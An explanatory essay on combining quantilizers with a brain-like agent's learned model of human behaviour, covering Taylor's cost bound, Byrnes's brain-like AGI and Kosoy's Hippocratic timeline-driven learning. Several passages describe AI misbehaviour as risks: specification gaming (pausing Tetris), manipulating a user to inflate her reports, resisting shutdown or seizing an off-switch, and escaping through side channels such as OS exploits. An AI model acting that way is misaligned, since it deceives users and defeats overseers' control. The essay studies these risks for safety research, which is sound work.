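# Quantilization Using a Brain-like Agent's Own Model of Human Behavior

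## Quantilizers, brain-like agents and the idea of combining them

A quantilizer is a proposed AI agent that picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the highest-scoring action. A brain-like agent is a hypothetical future AI that learns a model of the world from scratch, as the human brain may do, and chooses its thoughts and plans by the value it has learned to attach to them. Because that world includes people, the agent would learn to predict what they do. The proposal is to combine the two designs by using those predictions as the quantilizer's trusted distribution.

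Nobody has reported building such an agent, so the evidence on the proposal consists of theorems about quantilizers, arguments about how a brain-like agent would have to work, and experiments on other AI systems.

### Why maximizing goes wrong

An agent that pursues a goal needs a way to score its available actions. In practice, the score is a proxy utility, which captures only part of what people want. A maximizer always takes the action with the highest score. Giving it a proxy utility is a problem because its actions can have a hidden cost, which is the harm that the proxy utility leaves out. One way to define hidden cost exactly is to compare an action with doing nothing, judged by everything people care about. If the action leaves people worse off, the hidden cost is the size of the loss, and otherwise it is zero. The designers don't know the hidden cost of each action. If they did,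 they could solve the problem by subtracting it from the score.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper*, gives two examples of the failure she had in mind, in which an agent that is working correctly can find a harmful action that scores very well. A maximizer whose task is to win money on the stock market does not consider whether it sets off a crash. A maximizer whose task is to reduce cancer might raise the rate of some other terminal illness, since people who die of something else first do not get cancer.

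A sensible proxy utility is right about the actions its designers had in mind when they wrote it, but a maximizer searches all the others too. Among ordinary ways of trading shares, more profit usually does mean a better outcome for the owner. The most extreme profits lie among actions that nobody considered, where a higher score no longer reliably means a better outcome. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when somebody optimizes for it. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher whose account of brain-like agents is used below, gives a small real example in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), where a game-playing program paused Tetris indefinitely so as never to lose. His *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) adds that there is no principled line between a clever solution the designer had not thought of and a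 loophole in the specification. A search powerful enough to find clever solutions will find loopholes as well.

### What a quantilizer does

Mild optimization means pursuing a goal in any way that deliberately avoids going all the way to the highest-scoring action. Satisficing, an older and looser version, accepts any action that scores above some threshold. It doesn't specify which of those actions the agent takes, and a disastrous action can clear the threshold as easily as a harmless one. Taylor's quantilizer specifies how to choose, using a probability distribution over actions as well as the score.

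That ingredient is the base distribution, a distribution over actions that the designers trust to be ordinarily safe. It attaches a probability to everything the agent might do. MIRI suggests, as one possibility, the set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them. The quantilizer sorts these actions by proxy utility, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to a chosen fraction q, discards the rest, and draws one action from what remains. Write γ(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and P(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. Then:

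P(a) = γ(a) / q if a lies in the top fraction q, and P(a) = 0 otherwise.

(If an action straddles the boundary, it gets only the share of probability that brings the total to exactly q.)

The fraction q is measured by probability, not by the number of actions, and much of the safety argument depends on this. Suppose there are a million ruthless ways to reach a goal and a dozen decent ones. If people almost never take the ruthless ways, all million together make up a tiny share of the base distribution's probability, and the quantilizer will seldom choose one unless q is very small. Dividing by q scales up the probability of every action in the top fraction by the same factor, so actions that were rare relative to others in that fraction stay so.

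The agent's behavior depends on q. With q = 1 it discards nothing and simply imitates the base distribution, a special case noted in Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019). As q shrinks toward zero, the agent approaches a maximizer over the actions the base distribution allows. In between, it behaves like what MIRI calls "a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer", with the utility function favoring useful results and the base distribution favoring familiar methods. The formula also limits the probability ratio, which is how many times likelier an action is under the agent than under the base distribution. This ratio is at most 1/q for every action, so the agent's expected hidden cost cannot exceed 1/q times that of the base distribution.

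### A charity that needs money

Suppose an agent must increase a charity's income, and its proxy utility is the amount of money raised. Its base distribution is a prediction of what a human fundraiser would do. Most of the probability falls on ordinary, honest plans, such as writing to past donors, applying to a foundation, holding a dinner, or asking supporters to give monthly. A little falls on fraud, such as collecting for the victims of a disaster that never happened. Suppose also that the fraudulent plans raise more money than any honest plan and have a total probability of 1 in 10,000 under the base distribution. This figure is only illustrative, but it is fairly common for the highest-scoring actions to be harmful ones that people rarely take.

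A maximizer is certain to commit fraud, because the top-scoring plan is fraudulent and the maximizer ignores how rarely people choose it. An imitator commits fraud 0.01% of the time, the same rate as the fundraisers it copies.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 samples from the best 1% of the base distribution. Fraudulent plans are 0.01% of the base distribution and score highest, so they all fall within that 1% and make up one hundredth of it. The quantilizer therefore commits fraud 1% of the time, 100 times as often as a human fundraiser would. The other 99% of the time, it carries out an honest plan that earns more than nearly everything a fundraiser would have been likely to try.

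| Agent | Chance of fraud |
|---|---|
| Imitation (q = 1) | 0.01% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 1% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | 10% |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.0001 | 100% |
| Maximizer | 100% |

The last two rows are the same because at q = 0.0001 the top fraction contains only fraudulent plans, so choosing from it at random gives no protection. A designer who did not know how common fraud was in the base distribution would not know how low q could go before this happened.

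In practice, nobody could list every fundraising plan with its probability, but an agent that can draw samples does not need the list. It can draw 1,000 plans from the base distribution, score them, keep the ten best and pick one of those at random. About one batch in ten will contain a fraudulent plan, which then has roughly a one in ten chance of being picked, so the overall chance of picking a fraudulent plan is the same 1%.

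Best-of-N sampling, which is simpler still, draws N samples from a model and keeps the one that scores highest. With N = 100, the charity's agent commits fraud whenever at least one of its hundred draws is fraudulent, which happens in just under 1% of runs. That rate nearly matches the quantilizer's with q = 0.01. However, in about 37% of runs, none of the hundred draws falls in the top 1% of the base distribution, so the best-of-100 agent carries out a plan that the quantilizer would have discarded. Both procedures need more computation as the selection gets stricter, because the agent has to generate and score on the order of 1/q plans for every one it carries out.

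### The brain-like agent

All of this takes the base distribution as given. The brain-like agent enters the story as a possible supplier of one.

Byrnes's introductory series on the subject, which he revised in 2026, begins by supposing that someone will someday build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do the whole range of things that human intelligence can do) with principles of learning and cognition similar to those of the human brain. Such an AI would share the broad layout of the brain's algorithm. It would not be a scan of a particular brain or a simulation of individual neurons firing, and *Foom & Doom 2* is explicit that it need not have human-like drives. Byrnes classes the layout as a not-yet-invented version of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward and also uses a model of the world to plan ahead. He thinks such an AI would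 have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program that works this way, than with a language model such as ChatGPT.

The agent has a world model that starts out nearly empty and learns by predicting what the agent will observe next. It eventually contains a vast number of connected, unlabeled patterns. These will include a pattern for donors and another for fraud, but programmers didn't put them there and have no index for finding them. The human model here is the part of the world model that predicts what people would do.

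The agent learns value alongside its world model. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, written by a fellow brain researcher, explains this part of Byrnes's theory through what Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. These are circuits that predict how the fixed, inborn part of the system will respond to the agent's current thought. One of them predicts something like how rewarding the thought is overall. A thought can be a memory, a daydream or a plan, and the agent makes decisions by assessing plans. A plan that seems good stays in mind and begins to steer behavior, while one that seems bad is replaced by another, much as a person thinks of going to the gym, then thinks of going to a café and does that instead.

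The learned value comes from a built-in reward function. According to Byrnes, the human reward function centers on the hypothalamus and brainstem, makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and is the direct or indirect source of every human desire, including the desire for justice. In an AI, it would be a slot in the source code that programmers could fill however they liked, and Byrnes says that what they should put there is an open problem. Nothing else in the design supplies motives. He notes that if MuZero's reward were always zero, the program would emit random outputs forever.

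The inborn part is simple and the world model is complex, so the agent needs a way to attach reward to the world model's concepts. The essay in Asterisk gives the example of a researcher who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. No inborn circuit represents the concept of a scientist, but over his lifetime a Thought Assessor has learned that certain patterns in the world model tend to come before the inborn signals of shame, so the abstract situation comes to trigger that feeling. The same mechanism would work in the charity's agent. If the reward function gives reward when money arrives in an account, learned value will attach to every thought that predicts money arriving, including the thought of a fake disaster appeal. An ordinary brain-like agent with this reward function could settle on fraud without any special malice, just by thinking of it and correctly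 predicting how much money it would raise.

By default, it also wouldn't help that the agent knows honest fundraisers would never do such a thing. Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed who stands in a queue and gets ice cream after a few minutes. An observer without social instincts learns what Ahmed wants and where ice cream comes from, but doesn't come to want to join the queue unless it already wanted ice cream. Most people feel some pull to fit in with others, which Byrnes traces to inborn social drives. A brain-like agent would have no such drives unless someone wrote them into the reward function.

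During the first and longest stage of a language model's training, learning to predict that a person would write a certain word and learning to write that word are the same process. A language model fresh from that stage therefore imitates people without any motive to do so. In a brain-like agent, by contrast, predicting what a person will say and speaking are separate processes, as they are in a human listener. Even an excellent model of human behavior will not directly influence what the agent does unless someone builds that connection.

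Researchers disagree about whether AI will ever look like this, partly because they disagree about the brain. Byrnes holds that the cortex largely learns from scratch during life, and he thinks the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly and the brain theorist Jeff Hawkins probably agree. Most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides, reject this view because they believe evolution equipped the cortex with specialized modules, as does anyone who thinks evolution gave the brain something like a language model's pretraining. On the engineering side, Asterisk reports that many AI researchers expect sufficiently large language models to do without continual learning or an explicit world model. If they are right, Byrnes's picture would have little relevance to AI safety.

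The biological evidence so far is suggestive. A 2023 paper in *Nature* by Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly what one would expect if evolution had produced a specialized inborn teacher and left the cortex as a general learner. The finding does not test whether Thought Assessors exist or do what Byrnes says they do, and even the sympathetic essay in Asterisk concedes that the theory's details are far from validated. Byrnes does not claim to know when such an AI might arrive. When pressed for a figure, he offers 5 to 25 years for a superintelligent version, but says it could be more or less. The remaining question is whether, if someone does build an agent of this kind, its own model of people could keep it in check.

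### The proposal, step by step

The combined design changes where the agent's plans come from. Without this change, a brain-like agent thinks up any kind of plan its world model can represent and keeps the plans it values most. Under the proposal, it would take the following steps for each decision.

1. Put the situation to the human model and ask what a person would do in it.
2. Draw a large number of candidate plans from the answer, each turning up as often as the human model expects people to choose it.
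3. Rank the candidates by proxy utility.
4. Keep the top fraction q, pick one of these at random and carry it out.

Intelligence still matters, because a better world model improves both the agent's forecast of what people would do and its estimate of how much each plan would achieve. But the agent can no longer act on a plan merely because it scores well. In the charity case, it would consider a fake appeal about once in 10,000 draws, however attractive it found the idea, and with q = 0.01 it would choose that plan about once in a hundred decisions.

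The four steps leave some choices to the designer. "A person" in the first step could mean a random adult, an experienced fundraiser, or a fundraiser with a lawyer present, and each would give fraud a different probability. The proxy utility in the third step could be a score that the programmers write out or the value that the agent has learned from its reward function. Learned value is the natural option because the agent already has it and can use it to assess plans that no programmer foresaw. However, any flaws in the reward function would then affect the ranking, and quantilizing is meant to limit the harm from those flaws.

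Taylor's design already allowed for a base distribution made of human behavior. The new idea is to take that distribution from the agent's own model of people. Taylor's theorems assume that somebody has supplied the base distribution, and MIRI's own summary warns that the approach depends strongly on how it is specified. Writing down by hand the probability of everything a sensible person might do is hopeless for any task worth delegating. A developer could instead train a separate system to imitate demonstrations of people doing the task, but each new kind of work would need new data. Partly for such reasons, *Quantilization*, a reference entry on the internet forum LessWrong, treats the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A brain-like agent has to learn to predict people anyway, because it cannot raise money, or do much else among human beings, without a fair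 idea of how they behave. It would therefore learn the base distribution without anybody having to write it down, although somebody would still have to find it among the agent's unlabeled learned patterns.

Supporters of the idea hold that a learned human model supplies the one part of a quantilizer that nobody knew how to write, so engineers could try to put the theory into practice. Some critics reply that a brain-like agent is meant to work out things no person has thought of, which it cannot do if it can act only on thoughts that a model of people would supply. Others object that nearly all of the safety comes from imitating people, and that picking the highest-scoring of their likely actions adds too little benefit to justify the risk it brings back.

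## The case for: a learned human model makes quantilization practical

Taylor's theorems require little of an agent. To run a quantilizer, it needs samples of ordinary behavior and a score to rank them by. It doesn't need a list of harms or a definition of safe conduct. But in a discussion on the research organization Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of a related design called training a quantilizer an open problem. Supporters of the combined design think an agent that has learned to predict people has already done most of that training.

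Taylor's paper suggests learning the base distribution from human actions, as Adam Jermyn recounts in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A developer would train a generative model (one that produces new examples like those it learned from) on what people do, then condition it on the task. For a language model, Jermyn proposes a prompt telling the model that it is a good person with a certain task and asking how it intends to proceed. He is skeptical of quantilizers in other respects, but he thinks this step "seems quite doable". He warns, however, that the model might play someone who only believes he is good.

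### The cost bound

Taylor's central result limits how much worse a quantilizer can be than the people it samples from. In the three-step proof, γ(a) and P(a) are again the probabilities of action a under the base distribution and the quantilizer, and c(a) is the action's hidden cost, which is never negative.

1. For every action, P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q, which is the limit on the probability ratio.
2. Multiply both sides by c(a). Since c(a) is never negative, the inequality keeps its direction, and P(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q.
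3. Add up over all actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's expected hidden cost and the right side becomes the base distribution's, divided by q:

E_P[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of the base distribution, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Suppose a fraudulent appeal by the charity does $1 million of harm and honest plans do none. If one in 10,000 of a human fundraiser's plans is fraudulent, the fundraiser's expected hidden cost is $100 per plan. With q = 0.01, the agent's expected hidden cost is at most $10,000 per plan, and it reaches that limit here because every fraudulent plan lies in the top 1%.

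The proof holds whatever the hidden cost is, so the designers don't have to foresee or recognize fraud. They only have to believe that people doing the task in the ordinary way cause little hidden harm on average. *When to use quantilization* supports this belief by arguing that whoever writes the score may forget some possible failures, but ought not to forget the mistakes they make all the time. A charity whose fundraisers often committed fraud would have learned to penalize it. The failures people forget to penalize therefore tend to be ones they rarely commit, and a quantilizer rarely commits those either. MIRI applies the same reasoning to the worry that very capable AI systems would tend to seize control of resources whatever their goals. If such a seizure is very unlikely under the base distribution, a quantilizer is less likely to attempt one.

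The second step would fail if hidden effects could be good as well as bad. Suppose donor dinners also give lonely people company, which the proxy utility leaves out. A quantilizer that ranks plans by money may drop dinners altogether, and the bound doesn't count that loss. The bound is also only a multiple of the human figure, so it gives no protection if that figure has no limit. It also depends on γ describing people accurately.

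### Why samples are enough

The bound also holds, without any approximation, for an agent that only draws samples and never learns the exact probabilities.

Suppose the agent draws M plans independently from the base distribution, keeps the m that score highest and picks one of those at random. On average, a given plan a appears Mγ(a) times among the draws, and the agent picks each copy with probability at most 1/m. So the agent chooses a with probability at most (M/m)γ(a), and steps two and three still hold with M/m in place of 1/q. For the charity's 1,000 draws with ten kept, M/m is 100.

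Best-of-N sampling is the case in which the agent keeps only one plan. With M = N and m = 1, the bound is

E[c] ≤ N · E_γ[c]

This bound holds however the agent scores the plans. Even if a saboteur controlled the scoring and chose the most harmful of a hundred draws every time, the expected hidden harm would be at most 100 times the human average. This is especially useful to anyone who expects the proxy utility to be wrong in ways they can't predict. It also means that a brain-like agent needs only fresh, representative samples from its human model.

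Sampling becomes slow when q is very small, so one proposed alternative is an adversarial game between two systems. The first searches directly for high-scoring actions. The second sees each action and may bet, at fixed odds, that it came from the first system rather than the base distribution. If the second system could reliably make money, the first would be choosing some actions far more often than people do, and the first system's training would penalize this. Machine learning might be able to handle this game, but the guarantee would be only as good as the second system's ability to spot unusual actions.

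Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* adapts the quantilizer to finite Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of acting step by step. It gives an algorithm whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy, whose separate proposal appears below, concludes that quantilizing is not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization. The result covers environments that a programmer can write out in full, which a brain-like agent's environment would not be, so it supports the idea in principle but doesn't provide a method the agent could use.

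### Why no other rule does better

Taylor proved that no rule achieves higher expected utility than quantilization at the same risk, provided the designer knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution.

The first half of the argument shows that any rule with the same guarantee must keep each action's probability within the same limit. Suppose a rule gives some action b a probability P(b) greater than γ(b)/q, and the hidden cost is 1/γ(b) for b and zero for every other action. The base distribution's expected cost is then 1, while the rule's is P(b)/γ(b), which is more than 1/q. The designer can't exclude this hidden cost, so the rule doesn't have the guarantee.

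In the second half, the rule can give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q, and the probabilities must sum to 1. To maximize expected proxy utility, it gives the action with the highest proxy utility as much probability as allowed, then the next highest, and so on until the total reaches 1. This happens when the selected actions have a combined base probability of q, and the resulting rule is the quantilizer.

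The randomness therefore matters. An agent that settles on a single plan has a probability ratio of 1/γ(a) for that plan, which is very large because any plan specified down to the wording of the letters is very rare. *When to use quantilization* points out that the same problem affects an agent that maximizes its score minus a penalty for unlikely actions. This agent still tends to choose one fixed action, where all of the hidden cost might be, even though the penalty seems like a natural compromise between imitation and maximizing. A later generalization, *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization*, connects ways of randomizing with the sets of possible utility functions that an agent is guarding against. Taylor and Kosoy have worked out this connection for the quantilizer, but the essay's author does not know what uncertainty would justify softmax, a common rule that makes better actions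 smoothly more likely.

In principle, a designer can also use the theorem to choose q. If the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most k, then a quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected proxy utility minus k/q. *When to use quantilization* credits Kosoy with the argument that quantilizing gives the best such guarantee. This table shows the trade-off for the charity, using invented amounts raised and the $100 from above as k.

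| q | Average amount raised | Largest expected hidden cost (k/q) | Guaranteed expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | $5,000 | $100 | $4,900 |
| 0.1 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| 0.01 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.001 | $60,000 | $100,000 | −$40,000 |

Of these four settings, q = 0.01 has the best guarantee. Stricter selection raises more money, but the allowance for hidden cost grows faster. If every setting had a guarantee below zero, the agent would do better, by this worst-case measure, to take no action. Quantilizing must also gain enough proxy utility to justify using it over imitation, which it wouldn't if the best 1% of plans raised barely more than the average plan. *When to use quantilization* leaves open whether any realistic and important task meets these conditions, and says experiments are now needed to find out.

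### Targeted impact

The "Targeted Impact" section of Taylor's paper seems to offer a way around this trade-off. According to MIRI's summary, the designers specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer must have a low impact, without requiring a low impact overall. They might then get a larger share of the benefits of maximizing than of its downsides.

Jermyn says he could not follow the argument. As far as he can tell, the condition at the end of the section is the same as the one in the previous section, so it should produce the same algorithm. He can't see where the improvement comes from.

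One reading fits MIRI's description and explains the puzzle. The optimality proof assumes that any action could carry the hidden cost. Designers who know more about where the hidden cost can fall can relax the limit. Suppose they know that the harm done by a fundraising plan depends only on its method (a letter, a dinner, a disaster appeal), not its wording. Then the expected hidden cost depends only on how often the agent uses each method. The agent has to keep each method's probability to at most 1/q times the human probability, but it can choose the most effective wording within each method without weakening the bound on harm.

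If that is the right reading, Jermyn is correct that the original condition, applied to every conceivable cost, gives no improvement. The gain comes from knowing where harm can't occur, and it disappears if that knowledge is wrong. Assuming that the wording of a letter to donors is harmless could be such a mistake, because the most effective wording might well be misleading. A related idea is to guard only against costs that an efficient learning algorithm could detect, which would let a developer train the quantilizer and a set of possible cost functions against each other. Both versions give up some of the theorem's generality to be more useful, and how worthwhile that is depends on the task.

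### Kosoy's timeline-driven learning

Taylor's theorems cover an agent with a score and a base distribution, but not how the agent should relate to the person it works for or what happens if it can raise its score by misleading that person. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who looks for mathematical guarantees about learning algorithms, has described an arrangement that covers both.

In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes explains a setup in which a user and an AI share a single channel to the world, like a keyboard that either can type on. At each step, the AI either acts or delegates to the user. Because both have the same actions available, a probabilistic prediction of what the user would type is also a distribution over things the AI could type. Byrnes accepts that a brain-like agent could learn a probabilistic model of the user's keystrokes, so the setup is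 at least compatible with his picture of the brain.

Kosoy wants the AI to satisfy what she calls the Hippocratic principle: it shouldn't make things worse than letting the user handle them alone. To state this exactly, consider each possible world υ that the AI thinks it might be in, and any moment T at which somebody might measure the outcome. Let H(υ, T) be the expected value of the outcome, as the user judges value, if the user works alone, and let A(υ, T) be the expected value if the AI takes part. The principle requires, for every choice of T, that

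E_υ[ max(0, H(υ, T) − A(υ, T)) ] ≤ ε

where the expectation runs over the AI's own initial beliefs about which world it is in, and ε is some small number. Taking the maximum with zero stops the AI from offsetting harm in some worlds against gains in others. Requiring it for every T stops the AI from doing damage now on a promise to repair it later. An AI that always delegates meets the requirement trivially and is no use to anyone, so Kosoy needs to show that an AI can meet it and still help.

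Her demonstration is called Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user works on a task that either succeeds or fails, and keeps reporting a timeline, which is their estimate of how likely they are to succeed or fail by each future date if they continue alone. The AI learns to predict the user's actions and reports. It then quantilizes over a short period, using the user's predicted behavior during that period as the base distribution and the chance of success they would report at the end of it as the proxy utility. The AI then repeats the process from the new position.

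A report can be wrong because someone has hacked the channel or the AI has manipulated the user. Byrnes gives the example of a user who eats a cannabis brownie, which makes her more optimistic about the task but less likely to complete it. An AI that simply maximized her reported optimism would get her to eat the brownie.

Kosoy counts corruption as a failure of the task. So if the user's estimates are sound, her estimate of her chance of failing soon, δ, is an upper limit on the chance of corruption soon. We can define a plan's hidden cost as the probability that it leads to corruption. The expected hidden cost is then at most δ under the user's behavior, so by the cost bound it is at most δ/q under the quantilizer.

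Suppose the charity's director wants to pay for a new clinic. She thinks she has a 20% chance of eventually succeeding but, with a year to go, only a 0.1% chance of failing this week. The AI quantilizes over her week's work with q = 0.05, and predicts that at the end of the week she will put her chance of success at 30% on average. The probability of corruption is at most 0.1% divided by 0.05, or 2%. In the worst case, whenever there is corruption, she reports a 100% chance of success when the real chance is zero, which would inflate the average by two percentage points. The true chance of success is therefore at least 28%, up from 20%. The AI can do this calculation in advance and choose a q for which the improvement is sure to exceed the risk, or else hand the week back to the director.

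The AI has to quantilize over a short stretch. Over the whole year, the relevant figure would be the director's 80% chance of eventual failure, and dividing that by 0.05 gives a meaningless limit of 1,600%. The AI could avoid the futures in which she reports failure, but most of those in which she reports success might be cases of corruption. This would be the usual situation, because people mainly want an AI's help with tasks they expect to fail at. They rarely expect to fail over a week, so the AI has a reliable report to work toward.

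Kosoy offers quantilization here only as an existence proof. Her AI is defined to maximize the user's expected utility within the limits of the Hippocratic principle, and she uses quantilization over short stretches to show that such an AI can do better than delegating everything. Other strategies may work better. For instance, an AI that could assume the user was roughly rational might learn more from the user's behavior than a quantilizer does. Kosoy also hasn't supplied an efficient algorithm for learning to predict the user. She treats that as a largely separate problem, and takes the human brain and the success of deep learning as evidence that powerful algorithms exist whose performance mathematicians could eventually describe and bound.

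### Is a little better than human enough?

Kosoy thinks an agent confined to human behavior can do more than repeat what people have done, because the base distribution also covers what they could do. When Byrnes wrote that her AI restricts itself to actions it has seen the human take, she replied that it restricts itself to actions it is fairly confident the human could take in the situation. The director may never have written to a particular foundation, but an AI that understands her will predict that she might. It can do this in situations new to both of them because it relies on a theory of how she behaves, not a record of her past actions. Accordingly, in Kosoy's mathematical work, the amount the AI loses while learning depends on the number of theories it has to choose among, not on the number of situations it might encounter. A stronger human model makes more of the actions people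 could take available to the agent.

Selection then improves on that material, and the improvements accumulate over a long task. With q = 0.05, each of the AI's weeks is the sort of week the director would have one time in twenty. Her chance of having ten of those in a row by luck is about one in 10 trillion. (The corruption risk also accumulates. At 2% a week it could reach 20% after ten weeks, so the AI would need a large margin.) Kosoy describes the same effect in chess. The AI repeatedly finds a short sequence of moves leading to a position that the user considers good but would have needed luck to reach, so over a whole game it plays substantially better than the user.

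One critic raised an objection to Kosoy that also draws on chess. Computers now play so much better than people that people may have misjudged many of the moves both consider good. The user would keep being pleasantly surprised without understanding why, and an AI that understood the user's mistakes might use them to steer her. Kosoy replies that in each short stretch the AI aims only at the user's evaluation at the end of that stretch, not at a distant goal of its own. She adds that users can sometimes trust a judgment they couldn't make alone. If they know that a move came from an exhaustive search of the possibilities, they know it is good even if they can't explain why. This answers the charge that the AI would pursue its own plans, but it relies heavily on the user's judgment.

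She argues that a modest improvement is enough because, if people don't run such an AI, they will keep looking for a better design themselves. An AI somewhat more capable than they are would find a solution at least as good as any they would have found. An imitation of people is about as capable as people, and quantilizing arguably improves on it significantly, so to a first approximation the quantilized imitation is capable enough. The Hippocratic principle supports the same conclusion on safety grounds, since running an AI that satisfies it is by definition at least nearly as good as continuing without the AI.

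The comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't show that a quantilizer could keep up with a rival AI that isn't constrained in this way. Kosoy concedes that it might not, but holds that it may still be good enough. The comparison also depends on what people could do, in her words, "with sufficient probability". An agent that draws several thousand samples will probably find an idea that a good researcher would hit on once in a thousand attempts, but it almost certainly won't find one that no researcher would hit on in a billion.

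## The case that a brain-like agent must have thoughts no human model supplies

Byrnes thinks an advanced AI's most valuable ideas would almost never appear in a forecast of human behavior. In 2021, in comments on a post about his research agenda, he and Kosoy discussed her plan to predict what a user would type and then quantilize over the prediction. He called it a "nice end-to-end story". He shared her concern that something might corrupt the channel between user and AI, but he was more worried that the design would reach the limit of its abilities much sooner than unsafe designs. A useful AI should be able to come up with, say, a new way of thinking about AI safety. He doubted that this one could, though he said he might be wrong.

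### Discovery happens in thoughts

Byrnes roughly estimates that a person has about five thoughts a second. A thought can change the person's world model, and it can also start an outward action such as pressing a key. He considers the changes to the world model more important because people figure things out through them. A mathematician who stares into space for an hour may make a discovery without doing anything a camera or keyboard would pick up.

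Byrnes also thinks people choose their thoughts in much the same way as they choose actions. He compares trying to understand a new subject, by building up concepts and the relations between them, with trying to win a video game, since in both cases people try things, find out what works and build on it. Even someone lying motionless in bed can find one line of thought rewarding and another unpleasant. Byrnes calls this process "RL-on-thoughts", where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and argues that an AI needs it to invent concepts at a human level. Kosoy agrees, but she is trying to describe the process mathematically and doesn't think it invalidates her approach.

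If Byrnes is right, drawing more samples from the human model won't solve the problem. When a researcher is about to type an original idea, the AI can't predict the idea and judge how well it will turn out unless it has already had that idea and worked through its consequences. Kosoy's AI isn't limited to actions it has seen, but it still has to think of an action before predicting it. The AI therefore has to invent the idea in its own world model.

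### Inventing entropy

Byrnes's example is informational entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a source of messages is. If the source produces symbol i with probability p_i, its entropy in bits per symbol is

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.469 bits per toss, so no method can compress a record of a million tosses to much less than 469,000 bits on average. An engineer without the concept of entropy could spend years improving compression methods without knowing there was a limit.

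Suppose an AI operates in a world where nobody has thought of entropy, so it can't learn the concept from people. It might never acquire the concept, and its predictions about things like compression would suffer. It might instead start with an enormous range of possible ways to describe the world, some of which contain an equivalent of entropy, and rule out the others as evidence comes in. Or it might look for useful concepts on purpose, by noticing an unexplained pattern, deciding that it deserves attention, trying several ways of describing it and keeping the one that works.

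Byrnes expects that only the purposeful search can reach human-level understanding in practice. He also considers it much more dangerous than elimination. An AI that plans its own inquiries and reflects on its own thinking is already doing reasoning that could lead it to notice that it will learn more if nobody can switch it off.

Claude Shannon invented entropy in the 1940s, so an accurate model of people in this imaginary world should give the discovery some probability. That probability depends on how long a stretch of behavior the model has to predict. The chance that a given engineer will type out the theory in the next hour is so small that no practical number of draws would include it. At least one of thousands of engineers may be quite likely to find it within ten years, but to sample those ten years, the human model would have to predict how the engineers' understanding would change.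 Kosoy's protocol works over short stretches, so it would have to approach the concept through a series of slightly lucky steps. That could work if the user could tell at each step that the research was becoming more promising.

### Quantilizing only outward actions

One way to build the agent is to let it think freely and quantilize only its actions. This gives it what Byrnes calls a "superior epistemic vantage point", meaning it understands the situation better than the person whose actions it samples. The charity's agent might work out a theory that no fundraiser has thought of about why people give. It would then draw a thousand letters that a fundraiser could plausibly write and use the theory to rank them.

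The theory would improve the ranking, but it would come from a search that the human model does not constrain. Byrnes says that the whole problem of controlling an AI then returns, because someone must decide what the goal of this search should be and which strategies it may use. The designers can't answer that the agent is only imitating people, because the part of the agent that does the thinking is not imitating them.

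Kosoy replied that she had fully and formally defined what the AI should do, and that its better vantage point comes from having a richer prior than a human's. A prior is the range of possible worlds an agent considers and how likely it initially takes each one to be. Byrnes answered that Kosoy was treating the prior as something supplied at the start, whereas he thinks building one takes an agent, and that this agent can be dangerous.

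The cost bound limits the damage that a corrupt theory of donors could do through the ranking, but only if the human model is accurate. In a brain-like agent, the search that produces the theory of donors also helps to build the human model. If the agent had a reason to distort its forecast of what fundraisers do, and did so, the bound would no longer apply. Nobody has shown that a brain-like agent would do this, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

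Kosoy herself raised another danger, which she named "non-Cartesian daemons" and called "truly a serious problem". The computations an AI runs in order to think also affect the world. The AI might exploit a flaw in the operating system to send messages over the internet, or use its memory in a way that emits radio signals. Quantilizing over keystrokes doesn't prevent this, because none of it goes through the keyboard.

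She didn't have a very good solution. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting them, could arguably deal with the danger, but it makes computation far slower. A weaker way of disguising the computation might be enough. Another idea, which she described as vague, is for the AI to avoid running any computation whose side effects it can predict.

### Could a proof cover the search?

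Kosoy replies mainly by distinguishing what an AI should achieve from the algorithm that achieves it. Her protocol is a requirement that many algorithms might meet. An algorithm can consider a vast range of hypotheses without storing them all and eliminating them one by one. It could instead add detail to a rough hypothesis as it learns. Many people outside AI safety already work on efficient algorithms with provable guarantees.

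The guarantee she has in mind is a regret bound. Regret is the gap between an algorithm's score and the best score any algorithm could have achieved, and a regret bound is a proof that this gap stays small. If the objective gives a very bad score to an AI that seizes control of its off-switch, then an algorithm with a good enough regret bound won't do that, even if nobody has listed the ways it might try. Kosoy compares this to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every attack, including those nobody has thought of, as long as its mathematical assumptions hold.

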